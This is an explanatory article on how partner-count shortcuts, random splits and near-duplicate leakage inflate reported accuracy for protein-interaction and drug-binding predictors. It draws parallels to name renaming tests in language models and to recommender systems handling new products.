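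Accuracy usually falls from C1 to C2 and again from C2 to C3. *SPRINT* (2017) notes that nearly all the test sets in use consisted of C1 pairs, whereas in HIPPIE, a large database of human protein interactions, only 19.2% of pairs were C1, 49.2% were C2 and 31.6% were C3. If u in the formula includes every pair with at least one unseen protein, it was close to 0 in the test sets and 0.808 in HIPPIE. A model with a = 1 and b = 0.5 would score about 100% on the test sets and about 60% on HIPPIE.

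In *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) measured the decline for a related task, predicting which small molecules bind to which proteins. Drug developers need such predictions for new molecules and newly studied proteins. The team compared DeepPurpose, a deep learning model, with a formula that uses only how many binding and non-binding partners each molecule and protein has in the training data. Scores are given as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random binding pair above a random non-binding one, so guessing gives 0.5.

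| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Partner counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Both known | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Protein unseen, molecule known | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Both unseen | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The formula, which uses no chemical information, did as well as the deep network, DeepPurpose, when at least one member of the pair was known. When both members are unseen, the formula has no counts to use, so its predictions are no better than chance. DeepPurpose did slightly better on those pairs, but its score varied a lot between runs (0.61 ± 0.07).

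### How partner counts give away the answer

Partner counts are predictive because the training data are unbalanced. Some proteins, called hubs, have many known partners, partly because biologists have studied them more. Databases list few pairs that don't interact, so researchers usually create negative examples by pairing proteins at random. A hub then appears in many positive pairs and perhaps only a few negative ones, so a model that predicts an interaction for every pair containing the hub will usually be right on those pairs. In the data for DeepPurpose, 92% of the molecules and 52% of the proteins had only positive or only negative examples.

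Like corpus frequency, a protein's partner count is a number tied to an item's identity that a neural network can store instead of the facts the question is about. It measures how many other proteins the protein interacts with, but not which ones.

Eid, Elmarakeby and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, turned the shortcut into a formula for protein pairs. If A⁺ and A⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative training pairs that contain protein A, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the same numbers for B, then

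score(A, B) = (A⁺ + B⁺) / (A⁺ + B⁺ + A⁻ + B⁻)

Suppose protein A has nine positive pairs and one negative, and protein B has six positive and four negative. Their score is the fraction of these pairs that are positive, 15/20 or 0.75, whatever their sequences are. On three datasets of human proteins, the best trained classifiers had AUCs of 0.83, 0.99 and 0.92, and this formula's AUC was within 0.06 of theirs each time.

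Bernett and colleagues estimated how much accuracy the shortcut could provide. They counted the one-sided test pairs, meaning those containing a protein whose training examples were mostly positive or mostly negative, and assumed that a model would get all of these right and guess on the others. In the HUANG dataset, 87% of the positive test pairs and 86% of the negative ones are one-sided, so the expected accuracy is 0.865·1 + 0.135·0.5, or 93.25%. This is the same formula as for known and unseen items, with one-sided pairs in place of known items.

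| Dataset | One-sided proteins in positive / negative test pairs | Accuracy expected from the shortcut | Median accuracy in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 87% / 86% | 93.25% | 98.43% |
| PAN | 92% / 90% | 95.5% | 96.82% |
| RICHOUX-STRICT | 40% / 51% | 72.75% | 77.29% |

The estimate generously assumes that the shortcut never fails on a one-sided protein, but it still explains most of the reported accuracy on all three datasets, including one that its makers designed to prevent this problem. Richoux, Servantie and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing two deep learning sequence-based models for protein-protein interaction prediction*, had noticed that a network could learn that a certain protein never interacts. They built a strict test set from pairs that included a protein occurring at most twice in all their data. Their larger network's accuracy was 90% on an ordinary test set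 and 76% on the strict one, and they concluded that it was learning "by heart" which proteins interact often. A network with about a hundredth of the parameters did slightly worse on the ordinary set but reached 78% on the strict one. The rare protein's partner could still be common, so the shortcut may have raised even the strict-set scores.

### Masking the sequences

Even if partner counts alone can match a model's score, the model may not be using them. To test this, Eid and colleagues replaced each protein's amino acid sequence with a random one, kept it the same throughout training and testing, and retrained seven classifiers. The random sequences contained no biological information but still identified each protein. If the classifiers had relied on the biological content of the sequences, their AUC should have fallen towards 0.5. Instead, it changed by an average of −0.01, 0.00 and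 −0.01 on the three datasets.

The team then kept the random sequences and also gave each protein equal numbers of positive and negative training pairs. The AUC dropped to 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. Recognizing individual proteins no longer helped, so the unequal counts had produced the earlier high scores. All the test proteins in these experiments were known from training, so even a high AUC didn't show that a model had learned about binding.

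Chatterjee and colleagues obtained nearly the same result for drugs. When they shuffled the molecular structures and protein sequences among the items in the training set, DeepPurpose's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. But Eid and colleagues found that the shortcut affected models of drug binding less than models of protein interaction. They also examined eight models for a third task, binding between immune-system proteins and short protein fragments, and most still performed well on independent data. Six of the eight treated each immune protein separately, so they could not use differences in how often those proteins bind.

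Bernett and colleagues left the sequences unchanged but reshuffled the partners in the positive training pairs, so that each protein kept its expected number of partners but the pairs no longer represented real interactions. When tested on real pairs, some deep learning models still reached 97% accuracy, and simpler methods reached up to 89%.

One result, from the program SPRINT, doesn't fit. SPRINT predicts interactions by looking for similar stretches of sequence and doesn't use partner counts, so training on meaningless pairs should have ruined its predictions. It nearly did on the small datasets, but on the large ones SPRINT's area under the precision–recall curve, another ranking measure, was as high as 0.84. Bernett and colleagues can't fully explain this. The reshuffled data may have retained some usable information besides the counts, in which case the 97% isn't entirely due to counts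 either.

### Proteins unlike any in training

A protein can be absent from the training data while a close relative is present. Related proteins evolved from a common ancestor and often have the same partners. A model can then answer a question about a new protein by finding the most similar known one, much as it could look up a new name by using the answer stored for the nearest embedding. Whether this counts as generalisation depends on the purpose, but it requires no knowledge of how proteins bind.

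To rule it out, Bernett and colleagues divided all the proteins of a species into two halves, with as little similarity between the halves as possible. This produced three groups of pairs: those within the first half, those within the second, and mixed pairs with one protein from each. All the methods they tested performed at or near chance when trained on pairs within the first half and tested on pairs within the second. Training on the mixed pairs and testing on pairs within one half gave excellent results on several datasets. There were about as many mixed pairs as pairs within the first half, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. Performance depended on whether the test proteins had appeared in training, even if with quite different partners.

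The team also published a dataset in which similar proteins never appear in different parts and partner counts are balanced between positive and negative pairs. The best existing method reached 56% on it. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau at an accuracy* that deep learning models level off at 65% on unbiased data, far below the accuracies reported from random splits. If a model has a = 0.95 and b = 0.65, and 80.8% of pairs contain an unseen protein, as in HIPPIE, its overall accuracy would be about 71%. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats pairs with one known protein as if both were new.

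Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction*, studied a widely used yeast dataset of about 11,200 pairs drawn from 2,497 proteins. Each protein occurs in nine pairs on average, so few test proteins are unseen after a random split. They scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The median across their models was slightly above 0.3 on random splits and around 0.2 when no test protein occurred in training, with about the same number of training pairs in both cases.

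They also proposed a way to detect the shortcut without a new split. They compute the MCC for each protein over only the pairs that contain it, then average over all proteins. A model that gives the same answer for every pair containing a protein gets 0 for that protein, however well its answers match the protein's overall tendency. On random splits, this metric lowered the median to around 0.2, about as much as holding out proteins did. Using the metric with held-out proteins lowered it to around 0.15.

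The per-protein score removes only half of the shortcut. Suppose protein A has two candidate partners, B, which interacts often, and C, which rarely does. A model that adds up both proteins' tendencies to interact would accept B and reject C, so it could get a positive score for A without having learned anything about how A binds. The score of 0.15 on unseen proteins is better evidence of learning about binding, since the model has no stored tendencies for those proteins. But Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that similar proteins in training could still have contributed. Both versions of the score were lower on the dataset from Bernett and colleagues, which limits such similarity.

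The pattern also appears outside protein-interaction prediction. *Beyond Random Splits* (2026) tested models that predict how mutations in a protein affect its resistance to a drug. Correlations between predicted and measured values were 0.48 to 0.55 on random splits and 0.04 to 0.15 on unseen proteins.

Some methods can't be used on the hardest class, C3. *GATSBI* (2026) leaves out C3 because its protein embeddings come partly from a network of known relationships, and the method can't handle pairs of proteins that aren't in the training network. A language model with a fixed embedding table has the same problem with unseen words.

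### Why accuracy on unseen items can exceed chance

The main objection to setting b at 0.5 is that real items, unlike names sorted by coin flips, share features with known ones. A new protein consists of the same 20 amino acids as the old ones and often contains familiar segments. If a name's ending determines whether it belongs to S, a learner can classify new names, and a protein's interactions might likewise depend on features of its sequence. The value of b depends on whether such features exist, whether the model's input includes them, and whether training rewards using them.

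With AI-Bind, Chatterjee and colleagues tried to meet the last two conditions. They first balanced the data so that each molecule and protein had both positive and negative examples. In a network that links molecules to the proteins they bind, they took pairs at least seven links apart as additional negatives. They then trained a small neural network to predict binding from embeddings, which came from models already trained on 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins without binding labels.

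On pairs of unseen molecules and unseen proteins, AI-Bind had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose, 0.61 for another deep learning model and 0.50 for partner counts, all on the balanced data. Balancing alone therefore doesn't explain AI-Bind's higher score, which suggests that the embeddings contributed much of the gain. The unseen proteins had no binding labels in training, but they may have been among the 546,790 sequences, so they weren't necessarily new to the model. Some of the non-binding pairs in the test were inferred from a distance of 11 or more links rather than measured in a laboratory.

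The team's further check on proteins related to COVID-19 is weaker than it first appears. They simulated how well molecules fit these proteins, none of which was in the training data, and 74 of the 84 pairs that AI-Bind had ranked highest passed the threshold for binding. But the reported sensitivity of 0.76 means that these 74 were about three-quarters of all the simulated pairs that passed, so about 23 of the 44 lowest-ranked pairs must also have passed. AI-Bind's ranking was informative, since 88% of the highest-ranked pairs passed compared with roughly 52% of the lowest-ranked, but the high pass rate at the top was partly due to a lenient threshold.

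*SP-DTI* (2025) reports a similar benefit from features learned in advance. The model predicts drug binding using a protein language model trained to predict amino acids in a large collection of sequences. Its score fell by 6% on unseen proteins, while the scores of five competing models fell by more than 12%. The split held out individual proteins rather than families of similar ones, so relatives in the training data may partly explain the small drop.

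The highest scores on new proteins come from predicting whether two proteins have the same function, rather than whether they interact. *UNKAI* (2026) had an AUC of 0.90 on this task for pairs from groups of similar sequences that were entirely absent from training, and it did better still when one protein came from a familiar group. The results for interactions are much worse, although the test proteins were unfamiliar in both cases. One plausible reason is that proteins with the same function tend to resemble each other, so a model can compare the two inputs directly, as a network does when it classifies two items as the same or different. Proteins that bind need not be alike, so a model that predicts interactions has to learn which features fit together. A value of b measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to its value on another, even for the same items.

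### When a held-out split is too easy

Shared features can legitimately raise b, but it can also be misleadingly high when test items are near-copies of training items. Holding out items by name doesn't prevent this. For instance, the database of protein structures contains ten versions of one interaction between an enzyme and its inhibitor that differ by single mutations. A split that treats them as separate entries can put nine in the training set and the tenth in the test set.

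*Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) measured how often this happens with different splits. The team drew five samples of about 50,000 interactions from the database and put 90% of each into training. They then compared the three-dimensional shapes of the surfaces where the proteins touch, and counted the test interactions with a nearly identical one in training:

| How the team split the interactions | Test interactions with a near-copy in training |
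|---|---|
| At random, by interaction | 86% |
| By database entry | 65% |
| By date, with the newest in the test set | 61% |
| By sequence similarity | 30% |

Even the strictest of these splits left near-copies, because proteins with different sequences can have almost the same shape. Two enzymes in one benchmark share only 26.5% of their sequence but make nearly the same contacts with their neighbours. The percentages are for models that use the structures of protein complexes, so they can't be assumed to hold for models that answer "yes" or "no" from sequences.

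Suppose that 30% of the supposedly unseen items have near-copies in training, and that the model gets 95% of those right but only 55% of the truly new ones. By the same accuracy formula, the measured b is 0.3·0.95 + 0.7·0.55, or 67%. Most of the excess over 50% comes from the near-copies, so a reader who saw only the 67% would overestimate how much the model had learned about new items.

A suspiciously high score can expose such a split. *Generalizable compound protein interaction prediction* (2025), which introduces the model GenSPARC, found that predictions for unseen compounds were as good as those for known ones, or slightly better. The team suspected leakage and set strict limits on the similarity between training and test compounds. Predictions were then best for pairs in which both the compound and the protein were known, as expected. GenSPARC held up better than older models on pairs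 with an unseen member.

The dataset that Bernett and colleagues made to prevent leakage isn't free of it either. DataSAIL is a program that splits data into parts that are as dissimilar as possible. An *Addendum* (2026) to the DataSAIL paper puts the dataset's leakage at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for a split made by the program (lower is better). The leftover similarity can't have helped the methods that scored 56% by much, but it could partly explain the later 65%.

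Researchers also disagree about how much sequence similarity matters when the test proteins were seen in training. *Pitfalls of machine learning models for protein–protein interaction networks* (2024) found that results for such proteins stayed consistent when the team varied the similarity between training and test sequences. This is compatible with the other findings if the models were already predicting mostly from partner counts, since a model that has learned a protein's own tendency to interact gains little from similar proteins.

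Stricter splits leave less data. Veevers and MacLean (2023), in *Improved K-mer Based Prediction of Protein-Protein Interactions with Chaos Game Representation*, grouped similar proteins and kept only pairs in which each group occurs once, so that a model could not learn from how many partners a protein has. From 36,139 interactions between hosts and their pathogens, their algorithm kept 3,282 pairs, or 9%. Discarding duplicates at random kept 2,010 at best. Losing these pairs may do little harm to accuracy on unseen proteins, since in earlier work by Hamp and Rost, which they cite, training on several pairs per protein gave lower accuracy on such proteins than training on one pair per protein.

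The right split depends on how the model will be used. A laboratory looking for further partners of a well-studied protein will mostly ask about C1 and C2 pairs, and a model that exploits similarity to related proteins may serve it well. A laboratory that studies proteins with no known relatives needs to know how accurate the model is on proteins unlike those in the training set. A useful evaluation therefore reports accuracy at several levels of similarity, so that users can weight the figures by the kinds of pairs they expect to ask about.

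### Names in text

Programs that find the names of people and places in text can also answer from memory or from context. In "Toma flew to Lurn", a program may have stored that "Toma" is a person, or it may infer this from the words "flew to". A random split of the sentences will put most common names in both the training and test sets, so it mainly tests memory. To measure b, the tester has to keep some names out of training, and should score them separately from known names in new sentences. Unlike in the coin-flip example, context can make b high here, provided that training encouraged the program to use it.

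An average over all items can easily conceal a low b. In the syllogism test by Anand and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-2 with random vectors greatly raised its accuracy when X was an unseen token and slightly lowered it with familiar letters. If 1% of the questions contained an unseen X, the overall scores would be:

- original model: 0.99·93.3% + 0.01·2% = 92.4%
- fine-tuned model: 0.99·92.3% + 0.01·92.7% = 92.3%

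The model that almost always fails on new tokens would win. The fine-tuned one comes out ahead only when u exceeds about 1.1%.

Changing the names in a reasoning problem is a natural test. If Ann has five apples and gives two to Joe, she has three left, and she still has three if her name is Toma. A model that changes its answer when only the name changes is relying on something irrelevant. The tester must keep the numbers the same, because changing them can make the arithmetic harder. Replacing "Ann" with "Joe" is a weak test, since both names are common in training and u remains zero. A rare name makes the test stronger, and an invented name makes it stronger still, although a tokenizer may split the invented name into familiar pieces.

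Comparing average accuracy before and after renaming can miss the effect or exaggerate it. With 100 problems and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so scores of 92% and 88% could differ by chance. And if renaming turns five right answers into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones, the average stays the same. Comparing the answers problem by problem shows all ten changes. Işık and Li's consistency score does this for any number of renamed versions, but it has to be read alongside accuracy.

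### Products and their popularity over time

A shop's purchase data has the same structure as the data on drugs and proteins, with customers in place of molecules and products in place of proteins. Recommender systems commonly learn an embedding for each product from the purchases in the training data. Such a system can learn that people who buy a certain tent often buy a certain sleeping bag, but it has no useful embedding for a product launched after training.

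An alternative is to describe each product by its popularity over time, such as its sales rank in each of the past eight weeks, and to train the model on these histories without identifying the products. The model might learn that a customer who has bought several products just as they were becoming popular will want the next one that is rising. Swapping two products along with their sales histories swaps them in the recommendations too, so the solution is structure-based. In principle, it could work in a second shop that shares no products with the first.

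The model can't distinguish a tent from a blender if their sales curves match. In an invented example, a recommender with product embeddings predicts the next purchase correctly 30% of the time for known products and never for new ones, while one based on popularity is right 20% of the time for both. If u is the share of purchases that are of new products, the first recommender scores 0.3·(1 − u), which is higher than 0.2 when u is below a third. The embeddings would do better in a bookshop where most sales come from old titles, but worse in a fashion shop that replaces its stock every season. A system that used embeddings for known products and popularity for new ones would do at least as well as either.

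Popularity also let models of drug binding score well without learning any chemistry, but there it failed on new items. Those models learn how many partners each molecule has in the training data, so they have no count for an unseen molecule. A sales history, by contrast, is part of the current input, so a model can use it for a product that wasn't in the training data, just as it can count how often a new name occurs in a list. But a product has no sales history on the day it goes on sale, so a model that sees only popularity can't distinguish it from any other new product.
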